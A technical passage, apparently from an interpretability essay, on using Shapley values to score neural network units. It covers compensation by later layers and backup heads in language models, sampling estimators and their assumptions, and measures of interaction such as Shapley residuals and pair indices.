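To apply the definition to a layer, we can call a set of units sufficient if running them guarantees the full layer's output whether or not the others run. In the bottom circuit of the table, only a and b together guarantee the output of 0, so both are relevant, but both score zero. This part of the argument applies fully to layers because it requires only that positive and negative marginal contributions cancel.

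The complaint about irrelevant units is weaker. In the main example given for it, the feature with the largest absolute score is irrelevant. A similar layer has four units, p, q, r and s, and outputs 1 when p and exactly two of the others are running, and 0 otherwise. The full layer outputs 0, and q, r and s guarantee this with or without p, so p is irrelevant. Yet p scores 1/4, and the others score −1/12 each. But if q is pruned, p decides whether the output is 1 or 0. Its score reasonably reflects that, while relevance concerns only what keeps the full layer's output unchanged.

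The percentages don't apply to trained networks, because they come from weighting every possible function and every input equally, and a trained network is not a random draw from all functions. Exact cancellation should also be rare when outputs are continuous, though a score near zero can mislead in the same way.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) extends the argument to classifiers with more than two classes. It also proves that a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of changes that alters the prediction. For units, the counterpart is a minimal set of deletions that alters the output. For min(1, a + b), that set is a and b together.

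One of their classifiers has three yes-or-no features and always picks class 1 when the first feature is 1. Otherwise it picks class 0, 2 or 3, depending on the other two. For the input 1, 0, 0, the first feature alone determines the class, but it scores −0.04 while the others score −0.17 and −0.29. These scores come from averaging the class labels, as if class 3 were three times as much as class 1. If the value function v is instead the probability of class 1, the first feature scores 0.5 and the others score zero. The problem in this example is therefore the value function. Changing it would not fix the scores for the circuit with a − b, where v is already the quantity of interest.

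### Later layers that compensate

In a deep network, the function g that follows a layer's sums consists of all the later layers. Experiments on language models show that these layers often offset part of the effect of a removal.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed 1,209 factual statements. They removed one attention layer at a time, by resampling, and measured how much each later layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred answer changed. After some removals, a later attention layer contributed more than before. Late MLP layers (which contain the neurons) had been lowering that logit, and they now lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where these responses were strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

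Rushing and Nanda found compensation for single heads too, in several models and on general text. It was partial and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

Compensation makes a unit's direct effect differ from the effect of deleting it, but the layer game can still be additive. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds x to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7x in response. The direct effect is x, but deleting the early component lowers the logit by only 0.3x. If the later component subtracts 70% of whatever total it receives, each unit in the early layer adds 30% of its direct effect to every coalition. The layer game is then additive, and a unit's Shapley score equals the drop in the logit when it is deleted. Compensation creates interactions within the layer only when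 it isn't proportional to the direct effect removed.

For example, suppose three units add 1 each to the output, and a later layer makes up for any loss up to a total of 2. The output is 2 with no units running and 3 with one, two or three. Each unit has a direct effect of 1, a deletion cost of 0 and a Shapley score of 1/3. The scores add up to 1 because that is the difference between the output with all three units running and the output with none.

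### Proportional responses or backups?

Two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that much of the compensation is proportional. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) first compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream in intact models. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed the one before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite directions, and 0 unrelated ones). When they scaled a layer's output up or down, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. The correction cancelled some directions almost completely and reinforced others. A unit that writes strongly in a cancelled direction could therefore have a large direct effect and a score near zero.

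Ahmad and colleagues tested proportionality more directly. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied this signal in steps from its normal strength to its reverse, and measured the contributions of 81 downstream neurons and other directions. The contributions of 68 of these changed reliably and roughly linearly with the signal. Lines fitted to three of the steps predicted other steps well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model). Most of the 68 opposed the signal in the intact model and opposed it less as it weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights, and argue that apparent self-repair is the weakening of this existing opposition and doesn't require a backup to switch on.

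A counterweight can look like a backup in a joint game even when everything is linear. Suppose c adds 1 to the output, and r subtracts 0.7 whenever c is running. Removing c raises r's contribution from −0.7 to 0, but only because r has nothing left to offset. In the joint game, c scores 0.65 and r scores −0.35. In the layer game for c, where r always runs, c scores 0.3.

The evidence for proportionality comes from one task and from directions chosen because their outputs clearly concerned truth or falsity. Ahmad and colleagues also found that the response levels off once they push the signal beyond full reversal. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), a study of compression, gives another reason to expect limits. It reports removing ten retrieval heads one at a time from the language model Pythia-410M. The backup heads responded more strongly as more heads were removed. The heads that normally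 suppress the answer suppressed it less and less, and had almost stopped by the tenth removal. Once they stop completely, a further drop in suppression can't offset the loss of another head, so the next removal should do more damage. A Shapley calculation includes many coalitions with far more than one unit missing, so it can reach this range even if single deletions never do.

The best-known case of backups is in GPT-2 small, on the name-completion task that Zhang and Nanda also used. Three attention heads, called name movers, help the model produce the right name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowers the logit margin between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29. The combined contribution of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers kept the backups from responding by fixing their outputs at the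 original values, the margin fell by a further 0.57.

If the three name movers were the only players, efficiency would require their Shapley values to sum to 0.28, an average of about 0.09 each, even though these heads are a main route by which the intact model produces the name. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing them separately.

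Normalisation doesn't explain this case, because the backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance when the divisors were held fixed. It is less clear whether they are backups or counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads from the same circuit and found that seven follow their straight-line rule, all of them as counterweights. Either way, a later head's contribution depends on whether the earlier heads are running, so earlier and later heads interact in a joint game.

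### What averaging over coalitions credits

The main defence of the Shapley value here is that it credits units that single deletions miss. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to a useless unit in every measurement made on one unit at a time in the intact model. In GPT-2 small, ranking heads by the effect of deleting them one at a time scored only 0.60 at picking out the eight backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by how much that effect grew once the name movers were deleted scored 0.94.

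A Shapley calculation includes such conditions automatically, provided the backups are players. In a layer game, backups in later layers are not. In a random order, a backup joins before all three name movers a quarter of the time, so a quarter of its marginal contributions are measured with all three missing.

But the scores can hide which unit produced the output. Suppose one unit produces the entire output of 1 in normal operation and another takes over only if the first is removed. The coalition values are the same as for min(1, a + b), so both units score 0.5. Symmetry requires this, because the coalition values don't record which unit was active when both were present. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the layer that acts in the intact network or the parts that compensate after its removal. The Shapley value divides the credit between them, which is a sensible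 way to measure what the network can rely on but a poor way to find what produced a particular output, for which the direct effect is more useful.

Kumar and colleagues make a related point using a beetle that grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. Drawing on research into how people explain things, they argue that a good explanation picks out the temperature, because neither mutation is necessary when the beetle has both. They think dividing the outcome additively conflicts with this. However, if long wings are worth 1, the temperature's Shapley value is 2/3 and each mutation's is 1/6, so the necessary factor still ranks well ahead. Deleting one factor at a time separates them more sharply, giving the temperature a score of 1 and each mutation 0, but these scores don't show that the beetle needs at least one mutation.

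The other part of the defence is that a fair division was never meant to predict the effect of deletions. In a layer of n units, each unit joins last in 1/n of the possible orders, so the effect of deleting it from the full layer gets only 1/n of the weight in its score. The effect of each single deletion can be measured exactly with n + 1 evaluations of the network, one for the full layer and one with each unit removed.

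## Estimating the scores and what the shortcuts assume

Exact Shapley scores take far more computation than single deletions, because they require the value of every coalition, and a layer of n units has 2ⁿ coalitions. Twelve units have 4,096 coalitions, which is manageable, but forty have about 1.1 trillion, which would take about 35 years to evaluate at a thousand per second. Scores for all but the smallest layers are therefore estimates, and some ways of estimating them make strong assumptions about the game.

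### Sampling orders

The basic method, permutation sampling, is the hand calculation from the first section with M random orders instead of all n! orders. For each order, it starts from the empty layer and measures v again after each unit joins. It then averages each unit's contributions over the M orders.

Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, point out that each measurement is used twice, as the value after one unit joins and as the value before the next joins. An order therefore takes n + 1 evaluations and gives a marginal contribution for every unit. The empty and full layers appear in every order, so storing their values leaves n − 1 new evaluations per order.

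The estimates are unbiased for any game. If a unit's marginal contribution has standard deviation σ across orders, *SHAP@k* (2023) gives the 95% confidence interval as

$$\hat\phi_i \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{M}}$$

Halving the error requires sampling four times as many orders. The individual contributions are worth storing along with their averages, because their spread also helps measure how far the game is from being additive.

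The contributions in each order telescope, so the estimated scores have exactly the right total even when only one order is sampled. A correct total is therefore no evidence that M is large enough.

If v is an average over test images, additivity lets us evaluate each order on a fresh small batch, which further reduces computation. Ghorbani and Zou use 128 images at a time from a set of 25,000. Small batches make σ larger but introduce no bias.

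### A budget for 40 units

Stier and colleagues scored a hidden layer of 40 neurons in a network that classifies handwritten digits. Suppose such a network is 95% accurate with the layer on and 10% accurate with it off. The average score is then about 2.1 percentage points. Suppose also that σ is 5 points for every neuron.

| Orders | Network evaluations | 95% interval for one score |
|---|---|---|
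| 100 | 3,902 | ±0.98 points |
| 400 | 15,602 | ±0.49 points |
| 1,600 | 62,402 | ±0.25 points |

Stier and colleagues recommend at least 100 orders, based on tests with randomly generated games and a model of voting in the United Nations Security Council. In this example, 100 orders would be enough to distinguish an average unit from a useless one. We would need about 770 orders to distinguish two units whose scores differ by half a point, if the errors in their estimated scores were independent.

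They also offer a version that samples at least 500 subsets instead of orders, and say it takes 500 inference steps. It takes more, because each subset needs a second evaluation for every unit whose contribution it is used to estimate. The weights are a bigger problem. If the subsets are drawn uniformly, most contain about half the units, but the formula gives a subset of 10 units about 108 times the weight of a subset of 20. One or two unusual subsets can then dominate the estimate. Sampling orders avoids this, because every subset size comes up equally often.

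Worst-case guarantees are much more expensive. The proof of a bound in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) implies that all n scores are within ε of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

$$M \ge \frac{2r^2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

orders, where r is the range of v. For 40 units, an error of one point and 95% confidence, this is about 148,000 orders. With σ at 5 points, a normal approximation that covers all 40 units at once requires only about 260. The bound is so much higher because it allows for units that swing the accuracy by 100 points in either direction. It does show that large layers need few extra orders. Doubling the layer to 80 units raises M by about 9%, although each order then costs twice as much.

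### Pairing an order with its reverse

In the game of A, B and C from the first section, the order A, B, C credits A with 1, B with 3 and C with 1. The reverse order credits A with 2, B with 1 and C with 2. The averages are 1.5, 2 and 1.5, which are the exact Shapley scores.

Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) prove in *Shapley Values* that any order and its reverse give the exact scores if no dividend involves more than two units. A unit gets a pair's dividend when it joins after its partner. This happens in one of the two orders, so averaging them gives each unit half the dividend, as the Shapley value requires. The squared-error game for a plain sum has only single and pair dividends, so 80 evaluations are enough for a layer of 40 units.

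The result fails for three-way interactions. The dividend of a trio goes to whichever member joins last, so averaging an order with its reverse gives half to the first member, half to the last, and nothing to the middle one. Each member should get a third, and the estimate reaches that only after many pairs of orders.

Mitchell and colleagues compared five established sampling methods on tree-based models, for which they could compute exact scores. Pairing had the smallest error on all six data sets. The players in these tests were input features, but the same argument about dividends applies to neurons.

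*Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) shows that pairing reduces a score's variance only if the unit's contributions in an order and its reverse are negatively correlated. For example, suppose three identical units are worth 1 alone, 1 in pairs and 2 all together. A unit contributes 1 if it joins first or last and 0 if it joins second. Each unit therefore contributes the same amount when the order is reversed, so half of the evaluations are wasted.

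Mayer and Wüthrich also show that when a game splits into groups that don't interact with each other, even one order gives the exact total for each group, however the players within it interact. In their five-player example, one order and its reverse give exact scores for two players who interact only as a pair. The other three have more complicated interactions, and their estimates are −1.55, 1.48 and 0.34, while the exact scores are −1.11, 0.60 and 0.78. Both sets add up to 0.27.

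### Stopping early and sampling only the contenders

Ghorbani and Zou mainly wanted to find the 100 most important of Inception-v3's 17,216 filters. Their algorithm goes through each random order backwards, from the full network towards the empty one:

1. Remove the filters one at a time and record the drop in performance that each removal causes.
2. Once performance falls below a threshold, stop evaluating and record zero for all the remaining filters.
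3. Update each filter's average contribution and a confidence interval around it.
4. In the next order, measure only the filters whose interval contains the k-th largest current average, with a small tolerance. Stop when there are none left.

Suppose we want the top two of four filters, whose averages are 0.30, 0.20, 0.17 and 0.02, each with an interval of ±0.04. Only the second and third filters have intervals that contain the second-largest average, 0.20, so only those two need more samples. Choosing what to sample in this way is a form of multi-armed bandit algorithm, named after the problem of choosing which slot machine to play next. *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (2025) describes a variant, used in *SHAP@k*, that picks two players in each round, one inside the provisional top k and one outside it, whose intervals overlap most.

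Ghorbani and Zou compared their bandit algorithm with plain sampling on SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters. Plain sampling used around 100,000 samples per filter. The bandit algorithm used fewer than 10,000 for most filters, and on average 8.7% as many as plain sampling. The two sets of scores agreed closely, with an R² of 0.975 and a rank correlation of 0.988.

The figure of 100,000 is so high largely because the stopping rule is cautious. Ghorbani and Zou use a confidence bound containing a term that shrinks with the number of samples but doesn't depend on how much the contributions vary. With their tolerance of 0.0001, that term alone requires about 86,000 samples, even for a filter that never affects the accuracy. They take the close agreement as a sign that the bound is pessimistic. So the comparison shows a real saving for the same guarantee, but plain sampling would probably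 have produced usable scores with far fewer samples.

The bandit step assumes nothing about how filters interact. It assumes that marginal contributions have a known range, which is true of accuracy but not of an unbounded loss, and that the user mostly cares about the top k filters. The other filters get rougher scores. Because filters receive different numbers of samples, the scores are no longer guaranteed to add up to the right total.

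Stopping early, or truncation, does make an assumption about the game, which is that units add nothing to a nearly dead network. Ghorbani and Zou checked this with 100 random removal orders. Removing about 10% of the filters was enough to ruin Inception-v3, and about 20% was enough for SqueezeNet. This saves roughly another factor of ten. (Anyone reproducing the Inception-v3 scores should know that one appendix gives the threshold as 20% accuracy and another as 10%.)

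It also means that most of the contributions averaged into a score are assumed to be zero, not measured. The Inception-v3 run used 3,000 orders, most of which stopped before 1,500 removals, so the average filter had at most about 260 measured contributions. Even if we count all 3,000, the confidence bound leaves at least ±0.2 percentage points around each score, about 50 times the average filter's score. The leading filters stand out enough that this doesn't matter, but the ranking of the thousands below them is not very reliable.

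The skipped contributions in each order add up to the difference between the value at the stopping point and the value of the empty network. This limits the total error, but large contributions of opposite sign can cancel in the sum. SqueezeNet's task was to classify faces as male or female, with a 60–40 split in the test set, and the truncation threshold was 60%. A damaged network that always gives the same answer scores 60% or 40%, so a filter that flips this answer changes the accuracy by 20 points, which truncation records as zero.

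Truncation is also less useful in a layer game than in a game on the whole network. If skip connections carry the signal past the layer, performance may never fall below the threshold. With loss as the value function, there may be no natural threshold, because the loss can keep rising after accuracy has fallen to chance, as the network assigns more probability to wrong answers.

### Keeping only single units and pairs

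Bouchaffra's formula for attention heads drops all dividends of three or more heads. It gives exact Shapley values if there are no such interactions, but it can fail completely if there are. Suppose three units each send 1 to a ReLU with a bias of −2. The output is 1 with all three running and 0 otherwise, so the only dividend belongs to the trio:

| Method | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
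| Exact Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Single and pair dividends only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The order A, B, C and its reverse | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

The pairwise estimate misses the whole output because it uses only coalitions of up to two units. For a large layer, it extrapolates from a network with almost all of the layer's units switched off to one with all of them on. Comparing the sum of the scores with v(all units) − v(no units) would reveal the error here and takes only one more evaluation.

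Bouchaffra defends the approximation for systems in which larger interactions are weak or "predominantly redundant", and cites the negative triple dividends found in all three models tested. But redundancy is a poor reason to ignore an interaction. Suppose any one of 12 heads is enough to produce an output of 1. Each head's true score is then 1/12. Each head's own dividend is 1, every pair's dividend is −1, and each head belongs to 11 pairs, so the pairwise estimate is 1 − 11/2 = −4.5.

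The interactions don't appear weak in Bouchaffra's own measurements either. In the first layer of GPT-2, the pair dividends are between about 5.4 and 6.2, and the one triple dividend reported is −5.4. Each head belongs to 55 triples. If their dividends were all about −5.4, they would contribute around −99 to the head's score, compared with 30 to 34 from its pairs. The approximation was also unnecessary for a layer of 12 heads, because the values are entropies of 500 stored records, and all 4,096 values could have been computed without running the model again.

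### Fitting a simpler game

Another approach is to fit a simple game to a sample of coalitions and use its Shapley values as estimates. A game is k-additive if it has no interactions among more than k players, so an additive game is 1-additive. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier, 2025) fits such games by weighted least squares and requires the scores to add up to the correct total.

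This assumption resembles the one in the pairwise formula but has milder consequences. Pelegrina and colleagues prove that for k = 1, 2 or 3, a fit to all coalitions gives the exact Shapley values of any game, however large its interactions. For the three-unit ReLU, even an additive fit gives each unit 1/3. The limit on interactions matters only when the fit leaves out some coalitions, and then there is no guarantee about the error. In their experiments, k = 1 and k = 2 converged slowly, while k = 3 usually did best.

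Those experiments had between 9 and 14 players. A 3-additive game has 469 parameters for 14 players, but 10,700 for a layer of 40 units and about 167 million for a layer of 1,000. Fitting them uniquely requires evaluating at least about that many coalitions, so k = 3 quickly becomes impractical for neurons.

We can avoid this for pairs. KernelSHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) fits an additive game to sampled coalitions. *PolySHAP* (2026) proves that if we measure every sampled coalition together with its complement (the units it leaves out), KernelSHAP gives the same scores as a fit that includes all pair interactions. When we subtract the complement's value from the coalition's, a pair dividend d counts as +d if both units are in the coalition, −d if neither is, and 0 if they are split. Separate contributions of d/2 from each unit would have the same effect, so the additive fit divides the dividend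 correctly.

### Predicting the value of unmeasured coalitions

A learned surrogate is a small model trained to predict v from which players are running, and it puts no explicit limit on interactions. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used one to choose which whole layers to remove from language models. For the 32-layer LLaMA-2-7B, the researchers measured 8,000 of the 4.3 billion possible coalitions, trained a network with 64 hidden units on the results, and used it to score 80,000 coalitions.

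Using a surrogate assumes that a model fitted to the measured coalitions can also predict the others. Ding and colleagues trained theirs on coalitions that kept 18, 21, 24, 27 or 30 layers. Its predictions had an R² of about 0.94 on new coalitions of the same sizes, but R² fell to 0.25 when they replaced three of the five test sizes with 12, 14 and 16 layers.

This is a serious gap for a true Shapley value, because in random orders more than half of a layer's marginal contributions are to coalitions smaller than any in the training set. Ding and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing coalition sizes for training that match the amount of pruning they plan, and by averaging contributions over those sizes only. This is sensible for pruning, but the resulting scores measure what a layer adds to a mostly intact model. They don't estimate its Shapley value, and they need not add up to v(all units)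 − v(no units).

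## Measuring how far the game is from a sum

A unit's Shapley score alone doesn't show how strongly the unit interacts with others, however precisely we estimate it. But the scores of a whole layer also solve a least-squares problem, and the error of that fit measures how much of v the scores leave out.

### The best additive fit

Suppose we want to approximate v by an additive game, in which unit i always adds the same number $\phi_i$. Write N for the full layer. We choose the numbers that minimise

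$$\sum_{\varnothing\neq S\neq N}\mu(|S|)\Big(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2,\qquad \mu(s)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

on the condition that they add up to v(N) − v(∅). The solution is the Shapley value, a result that Enouen and Liu credit to Charnes and colleagues (1988). The weight μ is infinite at s = 0 and s = n, which is another way of requiring the fit to be exact for the empty layer and the full one. (Pelegrina and colleagues use the weight $1/\binom{n-2}{s-1}$, which differs from μ only by a constant factor and so gives the same solution.)

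The quantity inside the large brackets is the error of the additive prediction. In the game of A, B and C from the first section, all six coalitions between the empty and the full layer have the same weight, 1/3:

| Coalition | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Additive prediction | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Error | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

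The squared errors sum to 1. Any other three numbers that add up to 5 do worse; an equal split, for example, gives 1.33.

With 40 units, the 40 coalitions of one unit have a total weight of 1, while the 138 billion coalitions of 20 units have a total weight of about 0.1. The scores are therefore the best additive fit only under this weighting, and they may fit the layer badly when half its units are present.

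### The error depends on which coalitions we test

A common summary of the error is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average value. It is 1 for a perfect prediction and negative for a prediction worse than the constant guess.

If any one of a layer's ten units is enough to produce an output of 1, each unit has a Shapley value of 0.1. The additive prediction for five units is then 0.5, but the true value is 1. If we give all 1,024 coalitions equal weight, R² is about −280, even though the Shapley values are exact. R² compares the predictions with always guessing the mean, which is almost perfect here because only the empty coalition has a value of 0. Even the best additive game for equally weighted coalitions has an R² of only 0.01.

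*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) found negative R² values in practice. It treated the words or sentences of a text as players and tested each method on 10,000 coalitions drawn uniformly, most of which contain about half the players. It compared estimated Shapley values with Banzhaf values, which average a player's marginal contributions over all coalitions with equal weight and are the best additive fit for such a test. The Shapley values had an R² of 0.62 on film reviews of 8 to 15 words and −1.17 on reviews of 64 to 127 words. The Banzhaf values had an R² of 0.84 on the shorter reviews and 0.66 on the longer ones.

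Kang and colleagues say this is unsurprising, because Shapley values are meant to add up to the full output, not to predict the output for every coalition. For the short reviews, I think the gap comes mostly from the weighting, since the budget of about 16,000 runs was large compared with the number of coalitions. For long texts, sampling error in the Shapley values probably adds to the gap.

An R² for an additive prediction is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the coalitions were chosen. For A, B and C, R² is 0.82 over the six coalitions in the table, and 0.94 if we add the empty and full layers, where the prediction is exact.

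Shapley values can give a poor additive fit to v for two reasons. Either no additive game fits v, or one does but the Shapley weights pick a different one. Enouen and Liu propose a test for the first problem with input features: train a model that is a sum of one function per feature, and trust Shapley scores only if it can match the original model's accuracy. For a layer, we can fit one number per unit to the measured coalitions by ordinary regression. If this fit is also poor, the error comes from interactions between units, and reweighting the coalitions won't help.

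### A test that reuses the sampled orders

Permutation sampling already measures v after each unit joins, so the error of the additive prediction costs no further runs of the network:

1. Split the sampled orders into two halves and compute the scores from one half.
2. Go through each order in the other half. After every unit joins, compare the measured v with v(∅) plus the scores of the units running so far.
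3. Report the typical size of the gap for small, medium and large coalitions.

Using separate halves keeps the scores from fitting the noise in the coalitions that test them. Sampling more orders shrinks the part of the gap that comes from sampling error in the scores, but not the part caused by interactions.

We can also test each unit separately. A game is additive exactly when each unit's marginal contribution is the same in every coalition. If the contributions are constant, switching on the units of S one at a time shows that v(S) is v(∅) plus a fixed number for each unit, and the converse follows from the definition. So we measure how much each unit's contribution varies across orders, and how it changes with the number of units already on.

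In the two-unit circuits described earlier, a unit's contribution rises from 0 to 1 when the other unit is present if both are needed, and falls from 1 to 0 if either is enough. The standard deviation is 0.5 in both cases, compared with 0 for a plain sum, so it shows that the units interact but not how. Contributions that rise with coalition size suggest that units need one another, and contributions that fall suggest that they are substitutes.

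For A, B and C, the average contributions by position are:

| Unit | Joining first | Joining second | Joining third | Score | Standard deviation over orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.58 |
| C | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

A and C have the same score but opposite trends. B has no trend, but its spread is the largest of the three because it adds 3 when it joins after A and 1 when it joins after C. A unit with both a partner and a substitute can therefore show no trend, so it helps to check the spread as well.

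The amount of spread due to noise depends on how we measure v. If every coalition runs on the same test images, v is a fixed function of the coalition, and any spread beyond rounding error means that the unit interacts with at least one other unit. If each order uses a fresh batch, even an additive game shows some spread. For example, a unit that corrects 2% of images and never causes errors will correct a slightly different share of each batch of 128, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points. We can measure this noise by running one order on several batches.

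A small sample can also miss an interaction. If each of 40 units can do the whole job alone, a unit contributes something only when it joins first. With 100 sampled orders, a given unit has an 8% chance of never joining first, in which case its recorded contributions are all zero. Pooling the results of all units avoids this, because the first unit in every order contributes the full amount.

A unit's contribution can rise as more of the layer is running even if the unit doesn't work with any particular partners. If a network performs at chance until most of a layer is running, nearly every unit in that layer will add little early and more later. So it is better to compare a unit's trend with the layer's average, and to look for specific partners when the two differ.

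We can do that roughly with the stored orders by comparing unit i's contributions when j is already running with its contributions when j is not, using only orders in which i joins at about the same position. When A joins second, it contributes 2 after B and 1 after C, which correctly points to B as A's partner.

To measure a unit's interactions with a whole group of possible partners, it is enough to compare the effect of deleting the unit before and after removing the group. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in this effect equals the sum of all interactions, of every size, that link the unit to members of the group, where interactions are defined by removing units from the full network. After the reference runs, this takes two runs per unit.

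Their experiment on GPT-2 small also shows how to rule out general damage as an explanation. They sampled 5,000 random sets of three attention heads and chose the 16 that best matched the three name movers in depth and in the damage their removal caused. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the score for picking out the backup heads fell from 0.94 to 0.40, no better than chance. The backups were therefore responding to the loss of those particular heads.

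### Shapley residuals

*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) supplements each Shapley score with a record of what the score leaves out. The same four researchers had criticised Shapley scores a year earlier.

The coalitions are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, and an edge joins any two that differ by one unit. Each edge carries the change in v when that unit joins. For unit i, we keep the numbers on the edges where i joins and set the others to zero. If i adds the same amount c to every coalition, these numbers are the changes in a game worth c when i is running and 0 when it isn't. If i's contributions vary, no game has these changes, because the total change between two corners would depend on the route.

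The next step is to find the game whose changes come closest, in the least-squares sense. This is a projection, like dropping a perpendicular from a point to a plane. Stern and Tettenhorst proved in 2019 that the closest game's value for the full layer, measured from an empty layer worth 0, is i's Shapley score. The Shapley residual is the difference that remains on each edge. For unit a in the circuit where both a and b are needed, the closest game gives 0.25 to a alone, −0.25 to b alone and 0.5 to the pair:

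| Edge | Kept for unit a | Change in the closest game | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| a joins the empty layer | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| a joins b | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| b joins the empty layer | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| b joins a | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The norm of the residual, the square root of the sum of its squares, is 0.5. In the circuit where either unit is enough, every residual has the opposite sign, so the norm is also 0.5. In any two-unit game, the norm is half the absolute value of the pair's dividend. Kumar and colleagues use a scaled version of the norm in their experiments. The norm is useful for detecting that a unit interacts, but we need the signs of the residuals to tell partners from substitutes.

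A residual of zero means that the unit adds the same amount to every coalition. Adding the residuals of several units gives a residual for the group, which is zero when the group doesn't interact with anything outside it. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with the functions x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃, evaluated at a point where every input is 1, with each input averaging zero over the data. Every input has a Shapley value of 1 in both functions. All the residuals are zero in the first function, but only x₁ has a residual of zero in the second. The residuals of x₂ and x₃ add up to zero, so these two inputs interact only with each other.

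Their main experiment used a decision tree that uses the light level and the hour to predict whether an office is occupied. At a light level of 320 and hour 10, the predicted probability is 0.24 with neither input known, 0.40 with only the light, 0.25 with only the hour and 0.01 with both. The light therefore adds 0.16 on its own and subtracts 0.24 once the hour is known. The light's Shapley score is only −0.04, which looks negligible, but its residual has a norm of 0.20.

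An interaction can come from the network or from the removal rule, and the residuals don't show which. Removing inputs by conditional expectation can make even a plain sum non-additive. For example, Kumar and colleagues apply this rule to x₁ + 3x₂ and find that both residuals at the input (1, 1) have a norm of 2α, where α is the correlation between the two inputs.

The method needs the value of every coalition, and Kumar and colleagues say this limits it to 20 to 30 players. It could work on the 12 attention heads in a layer of GPT-2 small, but not on most layers of neurons. The spread test is a good substitute for those larger layers, because a unit's residual is zero exactly when its contributions have no spread.

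### Scores for pairs

Once we know that a unit interacts, we usually want to know with which other units. For units i and j and a coalition T that contains neither, the interaction in the presence of T is

$$\Delta_{ij}(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T)$$

This is how much i's marginal contribution changes when j is already there. With T empty, it is the pair's dividend. The Shapley interaction index averages it over all T, and we can also write it in terms of dividends:

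$$I_{ij}=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(T)=\sum_{T\supseteq\{i,j\}}\frac{d(T)}{|T|-1}$$

Among A, B and C, the index is 1 for the pair AB, −1 for BC and 0 for AC. In the two-unit circuits, it is 1 when both units are needed and −1 when either one is enough. Pelegrina and colleagues describe a positive index as a complementary effect and a negative one as redundancy. An index of zero means only that the interactions average to zero, since those in different coalitions can cancel.

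We can't add these indices to the Shapley scores to predict v, because the scores already contain a share of every interaction and the sum would count the interactions twice. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) fixes this by returning to the least-squares problem and fitting one number per unit and one per pair, with the same kind of weights and the same exact fit at the empty and full layers. The method also allows larger groups. The paper proves that this is the only index of the best-fit kind that satisfies natural extensions of Shapley's axioms to groups.

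An older index, Shapley–Taylor, also has the right total. It gives each unit its own dividend and divides all larger dividends among pairs. Three units that are all needed for an output of 1 show the differences:

| Method | Each unit | Each pair | Prediction for one unit | Prediction for two | Prediction for three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value alone | 1/3 | none | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Shapley value plus interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 7/6 | 5/2 |
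| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| True value | | | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Faith-Shap's total squared error is 1/6, a tenth of the 5/3 left by the Shapley value alone. But its numbers for single units no longer have their usual meaning. The −1/6 is a correction that makes the pairs fit better, not a sign that a unit lowers the output, since no unit in this circuit ever does. I would use Faith-Shap to predict coalitions and the Shapley interaction index to describe pairs.

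A layer of 40 units has 780 pairs, which is manageable, but a layer of 1,000 has 499,500. One option is to compute pair scores only for units with a large spread.

### Searching for a few strong interactions

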